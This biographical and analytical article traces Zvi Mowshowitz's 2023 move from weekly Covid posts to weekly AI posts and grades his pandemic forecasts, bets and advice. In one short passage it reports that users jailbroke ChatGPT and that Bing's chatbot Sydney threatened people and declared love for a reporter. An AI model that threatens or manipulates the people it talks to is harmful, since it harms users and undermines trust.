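# Zvi Mowshowitz's move from weekly Covid posts to weekly AI posts in 2023

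## The weekly Covid posts and why they ended in February 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American blogger who wrote weekly posts about the Covid-19 pandemic from 2020 to February 2023. Since then he has written weekly posts about artificial intelligence, numbered from "AI #1". Both series appeared on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

Before the pandemic, Mowshowitz spent about ten years playing the collectible card game Magic: The Gathering for a living and writing about it, he told Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it*, an interview for the podcast *Complex Systems*. He then went into sports betting, worked at a personalised-medicine company called MetaMed that never found a market, worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and traded cryptocurrency for a year or so. When Covid arrived, he was designing a card game. He is not an epidemiologist, and he calls himself an amateur in AI too.

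Mowshowitz also publishes his posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum that he described in *AI #1* as dealing with how to think rationally about the world in general and AI in particular. A good part of the audience for his Covid posts already belonged to a community that had argued for years about whether advanced AI might kill everyone, and Mowshowitz dates his own worry about this to around 2007. He therefore did not need to find new readers or form a new opinion when he changed subject.

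### What a weekly Covid post contained

Mowshowitz recalls that he began posting about Covid in February 2020, mostly with warnings and basic information. He soon settled into a weekly schedule. He followed a list of Twitter accounts only for this purpose, updated a set of figures and sorted through the news. He told McKenzie that hundreds of people had let him know they depended on the updates so that they could think about Covid less.

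By February 2023, the last month of the series, the posts had a settled format. Each opened with a short summary. Mowshowitz then gave his forecast from the week before for American cases and deaths, the figures the states had since reported, and a new forecast for the coming week, followed by charts of deaths and cases. After that he covered modelling, meaning anything about how the virus was spreading or changing, and then the week's Covid news with his comments. The last part covered other medical and research news.

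Two posts from February 2023 show how Mowshowitz made and checked his weekly forecasts. On 16 February he reported about 225,000 cases and 2,823 deaths for the week, a little above what he had predicted, and forecast 210,000 cases and 2,625 deaths for the next. On 23 February he reported 210,000 cases, as predicted, and 2,396 deaths, fewer than predicted. He adjusted state figures that looked wrong. Arizona had reported 23,000 cases, which he judged to be a backlog released all at once, so he cut the number to 4,000, which he thought high but plausible. Colorado had reported a negative number of deaths, so he entered zero. He also admitted that he had forgotten about Presidents Day, when fewer results get reported, and that this made the figures somewhat worse news than they looked. He treated cases and deaths separately throughout because deaths lag behind cases, so a missed forecast meant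 something different for each.

The news sections were more loosely organized. In the last post, he discussed a forecasting contest run for Virginia's state government, an Idaho senator's bill to make administering an mRNA vaccine a crime, and then bird flu, sperm counts and obesity. The week before, he had discussed womb transplants and the size of restaurant portions. By then, a reader who wanted only Covid could have skipped a good deal of each post. Some of this was surely taste, since he likes to comment on whatever he comes across, but it is also consistent with a shortage of Covid news.

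### From ChatGPT to the last Covid post

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users immediately began finding prompts that got it to ignore its restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking. In early December Mowshowitz gathered their examples into a single post. He had already written about AI that year, in a post on a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and in a response to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The response was his first commission. He had doubted that his thoughts on the list were worth having, and wrote them up only because several people offered to pay. Unlike those posts, the jailbreaking post covered a short-lived event while it was still going on. It became his second most visited post of 2022.

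He drew a lesson from it at the end of December, when he reviewed the year's writing. The material was interesting and important, but it was hard to track and would soon vanish, and he had bet that nobody else would write it all down in one place. He concluded that almost nobody makes such compilations, although they take fairly little effort, readers value them, and they leave a permanent reference. He resolved to make more of them. He later told McKenzie that in 2020 it had also seemed to him that nobody else was doing this job for Covid.

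The same review contained a second resolution that conflicted with the first. Mowshowitz wanted to write shorter pieces that would last and build on each other, because his biggest disappointment with 2022 was that so much of his writing had been ephemeral. One LessWrong reader agreed with the complaint and said he had come to avoid the posts for the same reasons he avoided the news. He found them in some ways worse, because he agreed with them so strongly and their examples of other people's irrationality kept provoking him. A weekly news post on AI would keep the first resolution but largely break the second. Mowshowitz did not discuss this conflict when he started one, though he warned at the top of *AI #1* that it was long and that readers should skip around.

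On 2 February 2023, just after the American government set 11 May as the end of the official Covid emergency, Mowshowitz asked when it would stop making sense to write about Covid every week. He had planned to stop when he ran out of material, but he still had enough for a post every week. He recognized that this didn't show that it was the right material or that a weekly post was the right form for it. He had not yet made a decision.

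Five days later Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Users soon discovered that the chatbot, internally named Sydney, could produce hostile messages. It threatened people, insisted that the year was 2022 and declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter. Mowshowitz opened his Covid post of 16 February with the Bing news. He wrote that his browser was full of tabs about it and that he had half-joked about having to switch to weekly AI posts. Everyone who replied had taken the joke seriously and liked the idea. He added that the times were boring as far as Covid was concerned, and that he was glad.

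*AI #1* followed within days, on 21 February 2023 or very shortly before, judging by two comments under the LessWrong copy. One commenter noted that it came out shortly before Elon Musk replied on Twitter to a podcast with Yudkowsky, and the serial number of Musk's tweet, which encodes the time of posting, dates the reply to 21 February. Another commenter had read the post before going to an Ash Wednesday service on 22 February. Mowshowitz said he wrote it as a roundup of Sydney and the week's other events in AI because he had all those tabs open.

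The last weekly Covid post came out on 23 February, after the first AI post. Mowshowitz later remembered the order differently. In the interview with McKenzie, he placed the joke about weekly AI posts after the final Covid post, as if his readers had talked him into a new series once the old one had ended. The post of 16 February rules that out. This is a small and understandable mistake after a year or more, but his version leaves out the week in which he was publishing both series.

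The number in the title "AI #1" implied that more instalments would follow, and they quickly settled into a weekly rhythm. In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz welcomed readers to "week three of the AI era", half-apologised for another giant post, and said that he would have to learn to make deeper cuts if the pace did not slow. By *AI #5*, the weekly post could no longer hold everything. He referred readers to a separate post, published the same day, on the open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models, and left the weekly one for the "tons of other stuff".

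### The reasons he gave

In the final Covid post, Mowshowitz borrowed a saying from a judge at old Magic tournaments: if your opponent does not show up, that is your best possible situation. He wrote that he had sat down each week hoping there would be nothing to report and the reports would no longer help anyone, and he thought that day had come. He would stop looking for Covid information and checking his Twitter list. He would still note what he came across, but with a much higher bar, and would write a separate post if something seemed to deserve one. He also stopped making formal predictions, saying only that he expected the numbers to keep falling slowly for a while.

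This first reason concerns how useful the news was to readers, not how many people were dying. The United States was still losing 2,396 people a week to Covid, a rate of about 125,000 a year, and a week earlier he had passed on a projection of around 100,000 American deaths a year from then on. On 2 February he had quoted the World Health Organization's appeal for governments to keep their attention on the disease, and asked why they should. In 2020 or 2021 a week's figures could change what a careful person did that week. By 2023, in his judgement, Covid had become one more disease, to be vaccinated against and treated like others. Whether or not he was right about the medicine, others had reached a similar view about the news. Johns Hopkins University was closing its Covid tracker, and New York had just dropped its mask requirement for health care facilities. One reader responded to the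 announcement by saying that the posts were technically still his best source on Covid, but that he had stopped reading them because the information no longer mattered enough.

His second reason was AI. He wrote that he had to go and see about the possibility of AI destroying all value in the universe, which was "not my desired first pick". His reluctance seems real, since he had expressed it before the series began. In his review of 2022, he complained that nobody had yet written a short, simple explanation of why advanced AI was likely to be catastrophic, and said that in an ideal world someone else would definitely write it. He gave a similar account in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast interview recorded in February 2024 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said he had started the work expecting it to go badly for him psychologically, but it had gone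 better than he feared.

It is less obvious why the danger became pressing in that particular fortnight. A rude search engine did not threaten the world, and Mowshowitz did not claim that it did. On 16 February he hoped the affair would make some people realise what such systems could do, but doubted that it would. In a darkly humorous footnote to the same post, he wrote that we were all going to die as before, but that this was now somewhat clearer, so perhaps someone would try to prevent it. On this account, Sydney mainly made the existing risk easier to see. He later told McKenzie more plainly that AI had suddenly begun to move much faster and people were making a lot of decisions about it, so helping them to think had become more valuable. He also said that the posts let him speak directly to people at the major laboratories and in national security, which was a reason to continue, though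 he could hardly have known it when he began.

His third and most general reason was that he believed other topics would be more valuable from then on. He closed the last Covid post by asking readers to stay while he explored them. Earlier in the post, he said he would much rather spend the coming months and years going deeply into very different parts of the world. Read literally, this was a promise of a broader blog, with AI as the first and least welcome topic.

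The Covid series was probably near its end regardless of AI. Mowshowitz was already asking whether to stop on 2 February, before Microsoft had shown its chatbot to the public, and AI played no part in the question as he put it then. This is some evidence against the view that AI pushed Covid out, although his phrase about having to go and see about AI invites that reading. The Bing affair seems to have determined when the series ended and what came next.

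His readers' enthusiasm also helps explain the move, though he did not list it among his reasons on 23 February. In his account to McKenzie it comes first: he joked, everyone urged him on, he thought "oh no", tried it, and people liked the result. McKenzie called this the best form of audience capture, the tendency of writers to become whatever their audience rewards. That may be fair, since Mowshowitz had worried about AI for some fifteen years. But the people urging him on already followed him, many of them through a forum preoccupied with AI. Their approval was good evidence that a weekly AI post would have readers, and weaker evidence that it was the best use of his time. In the comments on the final Covid post, one reader begged him to keep some kind of weekly post going, while another thought his talents would do far more good elsewhere.

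Two further explanations are only inferences, and the first is traffic. In his review of 2022, Mowshowitz noted that only one Covid post, a 30 June update on vaccines, was among his twenty most visited of the year, and that it got there because of a link from elsewhere. He must have meant the weekly posts, because a long essay on the lasting effects of Covid infection was sixth on the same list. So the weekly series was drawing an ordinary audience at best, while one post about ChatGPT came second. Weak traffic may have made it easier to stop, but there is no sign that it decided the matter. He never gave it as a reason, and he kept the series going throughout a year of weak traffic.

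The other inference comes from his coverage of the war in Ukraine, which was intensive at the start and stopped once events had slowed and become clearer. At the end of the year he was happy with both decisions, though he wrote that if there were ten of him, one could have kept covering the war. By February 2023, Covid developments were slow and fairly clear, while AI was moving quickly and was much less clear. He did not draw the comparison himself, but applying the same rule would have meant moving from Covid to AI.

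### A change of subject more than of occupation

Mowshowitz ended his weekly Covid posts in February 2023. That change and his move to full-time AI writing happened about a year apart.

Before Mowshowitz changed subjects, he went from writing alongside other work to writing as his occupation. In the winter of 2021–22, Holden Karnofsky, a blogger and philanthropic grant-maker, wrote in *Bet with Zvi about Omicron* that Mowshowitz spent most of his professional time working in some capacity with betting markets. Karnofsky was explaining a wager they had made about the course of the pandemic, and he mentioned the job as a reason to think he was foolish to bet against Mowshowitz. This was an acquaintance's passing remark and gave no hours. It fits loosely with Mowshowitz's own memory, in the interview with McKenzie, of writing about Covid "all day" after his card game stalled for lack of investors.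 Probably both are true of different months, or a little exaggerated. More importantly, Mowshowitz later described 2022 as his first year with the resources to concentrate on being, as he put it, a public intellectual of sorts, so writing had been his occupation for at least a year before the first weekly AI post.

The resources came from a small group of backers rather than from subscribers. Mowshowitz wrote unpaid for most of the pandemic. He told McKenzie that he then let it be known he would like support, and the backers, who have asked to remain anonymous, came forward. Paid subscriptions on Substack, the newsletter service that hosts his blog, were flat at a low level in 2022, and he had concluded that they would not be the main way of funding his work. He is therefore unlikely to have changed subject to raise his subscription income. The backers were already funding him while he was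 still writing about Covid every week, but because they are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether they had a view on his choice of subject.

The later change, in February 2023, was a large shift in what he wrote about. In February 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that he had been working on AI full time for about a year, having tracked it only somewhat before. He said he was more likely than not to be working on something related to AI between eight in the morning and six in the evening, and averaged six or seven hours a day. That is a full working day by most people's standards, so his description of the work as "full-time" is roughly accurate. He also told McKenzie that the work overwhelmed every hour of every day, which can be read as a complaint about the volume of news rather than a measurement.

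Mowshowitz also kept working on other subjects. In 2022 he had founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that looks for neglected American policy failures and ways to fix them, in areas including domestic shipping, environmental review and housing supply. A large part of the conversation with 80,000 Hours was about these subjects. He argued there that they mattered for AI too, because people with decent housing and some hope for the future are better able to care about distant dangers. He had made the same argument near the end of *AI #1*, writing that a growing economy in which people could afford to live where they wanted would improve the odds of handling AI well.

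Interviewers soon treated the two series as one career. Nathan Labenz, introducing him in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, called him an "information hyperprocessor" who had made a niche for himself "first with COVID and now with AI". By his eleventh appearance on the podcast, in *Pick Your Poison*, the hosts said he was writing five or more long posts a week, despite his earlier resolution to write shorter ones.

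## Covid forecasts compared with what happened

Besides his weekly forecasts of cases and deaths, Mowshowitz sometimes predicted how the pandemic would go over several months. Three of these longer forecasts had outcomes clear enough to judge: his entries in a contest in April 2020, a warning about the Alpha variant that December, and a bet about the Omicron variant a year later. He made a serious mistake in each and later said what he thought had gone wrong.

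### The April 2020 contest

In April 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander published probabilities for a list of predictions, most about the pandemic and a few about the coming election or his own life. Mowshowitz and a LessWrong user called Bucky gave their own numbers for the same questions. Early in 2021, Alexander graded all three forecasters on 20 questions in *Mantic Monday*.

Alexander used a logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. He adjusted it so that an answer of 50% scored zero, and he put a perfect result at about 14. This implies a score of ln(2p) per question, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A correct answer given with certainty scores ln 2, or 0.69, and twenty of them total 13.9. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores ln 1.8, or 0.59. If it doesn't happen,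 p is 10% and the forecaster loses 1.61. Somebody who always says 90% therefore has to be right about 73% of the time to break even.

Alexander and Bucky both scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Mowshowitz came first with a score barely above zero, and even that depended on a late change to one grade. The question was whether people would still widely consider New York the worst-hit American city, and Alexander had wanted to mark it false. He agreed to change the grade after Mowshowitz ran a Twitter poll and the respondents disagreed with him. Reversing the grade on a 90% forecast moves a score by 2.2 points, which is a lot when the total is so close to zero. The change also helped anyone else who had backed New York, so it probably did more to make Mowshowitz's score positive than to put him first.

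Two confident errors accounted for many of the points the three contestants lost. All three gave about a 90% chance that the San Francisco Bay Area's lockdown would end before the November election. Alexander ruled that it had not ended, so each of them lost about 1.61 points. Mowshowitz considered the result ambiguous, because officials had relaxed the rules and then tightened them again, but he still called his 10% for a lasting lockdown a really bad prediction and said it should have been at least 25%. All three also gave at least an 80% chance that PredictIt, a betting market, would settle on a presidential winner within a day of the election. It took far longer, and each lost at least another 0.92 points. A forecaster needs more than four correct predictions at 90% to offset those two losses.

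Mowshowitz then reviewed his answers, judging the reasoning as well as the result. He traced the lockdown errors to what he called the control system, in which people and governments take more care as infections rise and less as they fall. In April he had doubted that people would accept restrictions that made no visible progress, even until June, but they accepted them for much longer. He said that vastly underestimating this feedback was his biggest mistake of the pandemic. The same mistake led him to overestimate the chance that Alexander would be back at the office by the end of the year.

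He did better on questions about official and public opinion. Alexander gave a 20% chance that scientists would agree that the drug hydroxychloroquine worked against Covid. Mowshowitz lowered this to 15% because he expected scientists to resist that conclusion, although he thought the drug was considerably more likely than that to work. Alexander also gave a 50% chance of general agreement that America had been overreacting in April. Mowshowitz lowered this to 30% because he expected no agreement at all. Alexander later judged that neither agreement had formed.

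Mowshowitz's first place is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because he had seen Alexander's numbers before giving his own, and Bucky had not. He also gave betting limits rather than the probabilities he believed. If Alexander said 90% and Mowshowitz said 80%, he meant that he would bet against the prediction until the odds reached 80%, and his private estimate might have been 70%. This kept his answers close to Alexander's. He said it had improved his calibration, meaning the match between stated probabilities and how often such things come true, because his own view of the pandemic's course was overconfident. The contest therefore shows that he could improve on another person's numbers, as a professional bettor does, but it is less evidence of how he would have done alone.

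Alexander acknowledged that a lead across twenty questions could be a coincidence, but he did not believe this one was. He wrote that he would never bet against Mowshowitz on anything.

### The Alpha forecast of December 2020

By late December 2020, Alpha was spreading quickly in southern England and, according to early estimates, was about 65% more infectious than the strains it was replacing. In his weekly post of 24 December, Mowshowitz projected its spread in the United States, assuming about five days between one infection and the infections it causes. Where the old strain was holding steady, each Alpha case would lead to 1.65 new ones five days later, so Alpha cases would roughly double every week. At that rate, one case would become about a million in the twenty weeks to mid-May.

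Holding Alpha steady would have required precautions strong enough to halve infections with the old strain every week, and Mowshowitz did not think any Western country could manage that. He predicted a fourth American wave that would likely peak between March and May 2021 and might go well past herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that infections start to fall. He gave a 70% chance that the variant was infectious enough to cause such a wave before vaccination could prevent it.

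He took the control system into account but expected it to respond too late, and at first in the wrong direction. He reasoned that vaccinating nursing homes would reduce deaths by up to a third by the end of January, and that people who judged the danger by the number of deaths would relax just as Alpha was taking hold. By the time deaths rose again, infections would already have doubled several times.

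Two LessWrong readers found weak points in this. One noted that infections staying roughly steady all year did not show how much harder people could try if they had to, just as a room staying at 70 degrees doesn't show how cold it would have to be outside before the heating failed. The other pointed out that Victoria, Australia, had gone from nearly 700 cases a day to none in about eight weeks. That is at least as fast as halving every week, so a Western government had already done what Mowshowitz thought impossible, though from a much lower level of infection than America's.

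The spring wave never came. Four months after the post, a LessWrong commenter noted that the country was recording 50,000 to 60,000 cases a day, a quarter or a fifth of the winter level. The commenter was troubled that one of the site's most upvoted Covid posts had argued for a prediction that deserved such a poor score.

In a July 2021 reply to the post, Mowshowitz said that two of his inputs had been wrong. Alpha was about 40% more infectious, not 65%, and vaccination had gone faster than the 100 million doses in 100 days he had implicitly assumed. On his own five-day assumption, a strain that is 40% more infectious turns one case into about 12,000 over twenty weeks, roughly a hundredth of what the original estimate gives. He had also written in December that America could mostly cope with a strain about 33% more infectious, so his argument allowed for the possibility that the forecast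 would fail because the strain was less infectious than he estimated.

He admitted that the two inputs could not explain how quickly things had improved. He thought he had probably underestimated the effect of the seasons, and that fear of Alpha had made people more careful than he expected, which is another example of the control system. He said that, on reflection, he should have given the scenario 40% to 50%. In a later comment he called the 70% overconfident but was still happy with his reasoning, because the forecast had failed in ways he had identified in advance.

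This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't justify the 70%, which should have included the chance that the inputs were wrong. He knew that the estimate of Alpha's infectiousness was very uncertain. Still, things that have a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, and under Alexander's rule he would have lost 0.51 points for this miss, less than a third of the penalty for a wrong 90%. It is more worrying that he had again given too little weight to people changing their behaviour.

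William Kiely, a forecaster who posted on LessWrong and one of Mowshowitz's critics, had argued in December that the country would be close to herd immunity by May or June in any case. He had tried unsuccessfully to arrange a bet with someone who shared Mowshowitz's view. Kiely was right about the spring but wrong about whether there would be another large wave at any time in 2021, to which his final forecast gave a 25% chance. On 31 December, the last possible day, Omicron pushed average daily cases over the numerical threshold he had set for a large wave.

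### The Omicron bet

Mowshowitz correctly predicted that Omicron would probably become dominant in the United States. Soon after the variant appeared, Tamay Besiroglu, who had previously criticised him for overconfidence, offered to bet $100 against his $200 that Omicron would not make up more than half of sequenced American samples on any day up to 1 March 2022. Besiroglu argued that Gamma had become dominant in Brazil and Lambda in Peru, but neither had done so in the United States. Mowshowitz replied that the odds required a 66% chance by March, that he gave a 70% chance of it ever happening, and that his confidence was low. He did not accept the bet immediately. He would have won, because Omicron made up most American cases before the end of December.

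His bet with Karnofsky, about what would happen after that, grew out of an email exchange about vaccines redesigned for Omicron. Mowshowitz thought they were not worth campaigning for because, even with immediate approval, they would arrive after the wave he thought would probably be the last. He gave a 70% chance that Omicron would sweep through the country by 1 March 2022, leaving herd immunity and something like the end of the pandemic. Karnofsky gave it 50%, and said he would have gone lower if he had not known Mowshowitz's view.

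They settled on a test covering the fourteen months from January 2022 to February 2023. If at least 75% of American cases in that period fell in the first two months, Karnofsky would pay $40. Otherwise Mowshowitz would pay $60. These stakes break even at a probability of 60%, halfway between their estimates, so each man expected to profit by his own reckoning:

- Mowshowitz, at 70%: 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $60 = $10
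- Karnofsky, at 50%: 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $40 = $10

This leaves out a clause that made the bet a draw if counting cases from a strain later than Omicron changed the winner from Mowshowitz to Karnofsky.

Karnofsky objected that simple epidemic models had repeatedly predicted one huge wave followed by the end of the crisis, and that this kept failing to happen. He did not know whether this was because people changed their behaviour or because the population was split into groups that rarely mixed. When Mowshowitz sent him the spreadsheet behind the forecast, he only glanced at it, but he noticed that one formula ran all the way down the key column and said this was the main thing he wanted to bet against. Mowshowitz agreed that past failures were the reason to doubt him, but answered that the forces behind this wave were much stronger and would be hard to overcome through changes in behaviour.

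He was largely right about the wave but lost the bet, because its terms were much harder to meet than the idea behind them. The bet required 75% of cases to fall in the first two months, so the following twelve could contain only a third as many. The United States recorded roughly 24 million cases in January and February, which left room for about 8 million more, or about 150,000 a week. Mowshowitz was reporting 807,000 a week at the end of July 2022, and the figure was still 210,000 in the last week of his series.

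He conceded later in 2022, under the heading "I Lose a Bet". He wrote that the question of what counts as Omicron strongly affected who had the better side of the bet and was a key insight into his mistake. He may have been referring to the later waves of 2022, which came from descendants of the original Omicron. These still counted as Omicron for the bet, so the clause for a draw did not apply, but they could infect people whom the first wave should have made immune.

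Kiely disagreed about where the mistake lay. Karnofsky had asked readers in *Fun exercise* which side of the bet they would want. In the thread that followed, Kiely noted that there could be a gigantic wave, a rapid fall and a real end to the pandemic with only half of the cases arriving by the end of February. He gave Mowshowitz about a 5% chance, then raised it to about 20% out of respect for the two men's judgement. He guessed that Mowshowitz had given the general idea a 70% probability and never recalculated it for the exact terms. After the loss, Kiely argued that treating the descendants as separate strains would only have made a draw more likely, and that Mowshowitz's chance of winning, if anyone won, had never been above 50%.

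Kiely's explanation is better. The definition of Omicron affected the value of the bet, since changing a loss to a draw would have saved Mowshowitz $60. But it could not have turned a loss into a win, and he could have done the arithmetic on the 75% threshold the day they agreed to it. Given his background in betting, accepting those terms is a more surprising error than misjudging a virus.

The closing forecast for *Will Holden win his Bet with Zvi about Omicron* (2022), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave Karnofsky a 98% chance of winning. Most of the result was known by then, so it isn't evidence that the crowd had predicted the outcome early. Kiely lowered his own forecast from 95% to 68% for a couple of weeks in April, because either Karnofsky or Mowshowitz could ask a third party to adjust the case figures for infections that tests had missed.

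### The one-week forecasts

The weekly forecasts look much better. Six posts from the last year of the series are a fair sample: *Covid 5/26/22* (2022) from the spring; *Covid 7/14/22* (2022), *Covid 7/21/22* (2022) and *Covid 7/28/22* (2022) from a summer of high case numbers; *Covid 10/13/22* (2022) from a quieter autumn; and the final post, from February 2023.

| Post with the result | Cases predicted | Cases reported | Deaths predicted | Deaths reported |
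|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Covid 5/26/22* | 700,000 | 643,000 | 2,100 | 2,337 |
| *Covid 7/14/22* | 700,000 | 746,000 | 2,250 | 2,885 |
| *Covid 7/21/22* | 750,000 | 770,000 | 2,450 | 2,453 |
| *Covid 7/28/22* | 780,000 | 807,000 | 2,450 | 2,964 |
| *Covid 10/13/22* | 221,000 | 234,000 | 2,300 | 2,460 |
| 23 February 2023 | 210,000 | 210,000 | 2,625 | 2,396 |

On average, reported cases differed from Mowshowitz's forecasts by 4% to 5%, and deaths by about 13%. Deaths were harder to predict, partly because states reported them in uneven batches. In mid-July, he thought a jump to 2,885 deaths was probably a flaw in the data and predicted a fall to 2,450. The next week's figure was 2,453. He then predicted no change, but deaths rose by 21%.

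Small errors prove little when the numbers hardly change, so it is fairer to compare Mowshowitz's forecasts with a baseline that repeats the previous week's figures. Four of the six weeks allow this comparison: the last two in July, the one in October and the one in February. The baseline missed cases by about 7% on average, while he missed by 3%. For deaths, the baseline missed by about 15% and he missed by 9%. He was closer on cases in all four weeks and on deaths in three, with the end of July effectively a tie. Four weeks is a small sample, but it suggests that his forecasts added information beyond the previous week's figures.

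His forecasts were also fairly close in more turbulent periods. In the week before his Alpha post, near the height of the first winter, he predicted an average of 2,850 deaths a day, and the actual figure was 2,677. His forecast of 11.5 million tests with 13.1% positive implied about 1.51 million cases, and about 1.47 million were reported. In February 2022, as the first Omicron wave receded, deaths came in slightly below his forecast. He explained in *Covid 2/10/22* (2022) that the Midwest had probably peaked early. He used cases from three weeks earlier to predict deaths and expected steep falls to begin only in the week after next, but said that little was known about Omicron's timing and that he was ready to be surprised.

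Mowshowitz predicted the next week's numbers better than the course of a wave, as far as two such different tests can be compared. His weekly forecasts were single figures without probabilities, so they can't be used to judge his calibration, which was the problem with his longer forecasts. The weekly forecasts were also easier, because most of the people who would die in a given week had caught the virus well before he made the forecast, and the public had little time to change its behaviour within seven days. He could also correct himself every Thursday, whereas a forecast for a whole wave can't be corrected along the way. An error of 5% a week in the same direction grows to a factor of 2.7 over twenty weeks.

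## Covid advice and policy judgements in hindsight

Much of what readers took from the Covid posts was advice and opinion that had no date or probability attached. Mowshowitz told them which epidemic model to ignore, which precautions to drop and which drug deserved wider use, and he had a low opinion of the agencies in charge. Later evidence bears on most of these judgements, but it seldom settles them as clearly as a lost bet would.

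### The dispute over early warning

Some LessWrong users have credited their community with foreseeing the pandemic before others did. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed LessWrong's early posts and concluded that this was a myth. On 2 February 2020, the *New York Times* reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic. On 25 February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and San Francisco declared an emergency. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February.

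Mowshowitz does no better by this test. He remembers posting warnings in February, but his Covid series on LessWrong starts on 2 March. The second post, on 13 March, discussed what schools do besides teach. Fifteen more states closed their schools that day. On 17 March he wrote that he regretted not selling everything and betting against the market, and explained that he had not expected things to get this bad. Bouchard counts this as evidence that he did not call the pandemic early, and it is hard to read it any other way.

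One commenter noted that Dominic Cummings, then among the most powerful people in the British government, credits the community with convincing him that the country's policy had to change, so the danger can't have been obvious to everyone. Another answered that this showed only whose blogs Cummings read, not who had been first. A third remembered telling their parents to wear masks at the airport when the American government did not recommend it. A fourth had heard that some members foresaw a lockdown and chose whom to spend it with. Bouchard's search would not have found private preparations like these, so some people may well have acted early. But no commenter identified a published warning from LessWrong or Mowshowitz that came before the official ones.

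Bouchard did not assess what Mowshowitz wrote once the pandemic was under way. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, was scathing about amateur commentary in general. In April 2020 he told 80,000 Hours that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the discussion among effective altruists, and that fast "pandemic blogging" left too little time to check the literature. He would have preferred bloggers to pass on what specialists were saying.

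### The IHME model

Much depended on which specialists they chose. The best-known American projection that month came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and people in government and the media were repeating its figure of about 60,000 deaths. On 11 April Mowshowitz called the model obvious nonsense.

IHME's researchers estimated how long deaths in a state would keep growing exponentially based on which of four measures it had adopted: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home and restricting travel. A day with one measure in force counted as 0.67 of a day of growth, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. They also assumed that every state would adopt the missing measures within a week. The model projected 61,545 American deaths, with none from 20 June onwards and New York's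 last on 20 May. Since deaths come about three weeks after infection, Mowshowitz pointed out, this implied that nobody in New York State would catch the virus after April, even though the subway was still running. He thought 60,000 deaths was a lower limit, not a central estimate.

One commenter objected that Mowshowitz had misread the zero. IHME was fitting curves to deaths recorded elsewhere, and the zero meant only that a state would follow the path of places that had already locked down. The correction is fair, but the curves still fell too fast. Another commenter noted that Italy's daily deaths were at 67% of their peak fifteen days after it, whereas IHME expected New York's to drop to 6% in the same time.

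IHME's 95% interval ran from 26,487 to 155,315 deaths, according to Windypundit's *A Brief and Unnecessary Defense of Epidemic Models* (2020). The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) put the toll at 156,000 on 4 August, when the epidemic should have been close to eradication, and IHME (2020) put it at 158,000 two days later. The toll was about two and a half times the projection and had passed the top of the interval within four months. The United States never had a clean break between waves, which IHME's defenders would need in order to argue that it had projected only a first wave.

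In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant, Samia and colleagues tested the model over much shorter periods. At the end of March and the start of April, between 51% and 76% of states had next-day deaths outside the 95% interval, when only 5% should have. The April versions did better on this test, mainly because IHME had widened the intervals. On the day Mowshowitz wrote, 94% of locations fell inside the interval, so the version he criticized would nearly have passed. But he was objecting to its forecasts for the months ahead, which were badly wrong.

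Mowshowitz was right, but specialists were reaching the same view. *Caution Warranted* (2020), a letter in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, appeared three days after his post, and KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* reported criticism from epidemiologists.

He drew a less convincing general rule from the case, that a model which gives a definitely wrong answer anywhere is useless everywhere. Yet a commenter found that IHME was not far off on the date of peak hospital use in states that were then peaking. IHME also rebuilt its model. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (2021), Friedman, Liu and colleagues compared seven models and found that IHME's October 2020 forecasts missed cumulative deaths by a median of 9.4% after six weeks, among the best results. Friedman, Liu and colleagues were on IHME's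 own forecasting team, but they published their data and code.

### Surfaces, masks and reopening

Around the start of June 2020, Mowshowitz published a summary of his views on the virus. He argued that a few risky activities, mainly talking to people indoors, accounted for most of a person's risk, and that surfaces were mostly harmless. Months into the pandemic, he knew of no concrete case of infection from a surface. He accepted that it must happen occasionally, but thought it was very hard to pick up enough live virus that way. People who were afraid to touch a pizza box ended up going to crowded grocery stores instead.

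Another user pointed readers to *On Covid-19 Superspreader Events in 28 Countries*, a post from April, for his reasoning. Others looked for counterexamples, and one cited a case in Singapore. Mowshowitz agreed that, if true, it showed infection from surfaces was possible. Another cited a South African hospital where a nurse may have carried the virus between patients, though the "surface" in that case was a person's hands. In the LessWrong thread *Can Covid-19 spread by surface transmission*, a user mentioned people who fell ill after entering rooms that infected people had recently left, but they could equally have caught the virus from the air.

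The advice held up. Emanuel Goldman, a microbiologist at Rutgers, made a similar case in *The Lancet* after other journals had rejected his essay. By February 2021 the technology blogger John Gruber (2021) was quoting an article inspired by Goldman's essay that dismissed scrubbing as "hygiene theater". Mowshowitz repeated the advice unchanged in *Omicron My Current Model*. The advice led one reader to stop cleaning groceries and putting takeaway food in the oven for fifteen minutes. Another stopped washing packages, and he and his housemates stopped avoiding people in the street.

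Mowshowitz changed his mind about the outdoors. In March he found it "very strange" that San Francisco's lockdown allowed walks, but by June he thought an activity was perhaps five to ten times as risky indoors as outside. In June he was also almost certain that cloth masks cut risk by at least a quarter when both people wore them, and thought the true figure was probably between a half and three-quarters. Lewis had warned in April that health workers given cloth masks in a trial did worse than the control group, although many of the controls wore medical masks. In his Omicron summary, Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic about cloth masks but still confident in tighter N95s. How much masks achieve in ordinary use remains disputed.

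His view of reopening proved wrong within weeks. He wrote that places like Georgia and Texas had seen no spike because the activities people had resumed weren't important. A reader later pointed out that both states had since had spikes and asked him to correct the post.

### Long Covid

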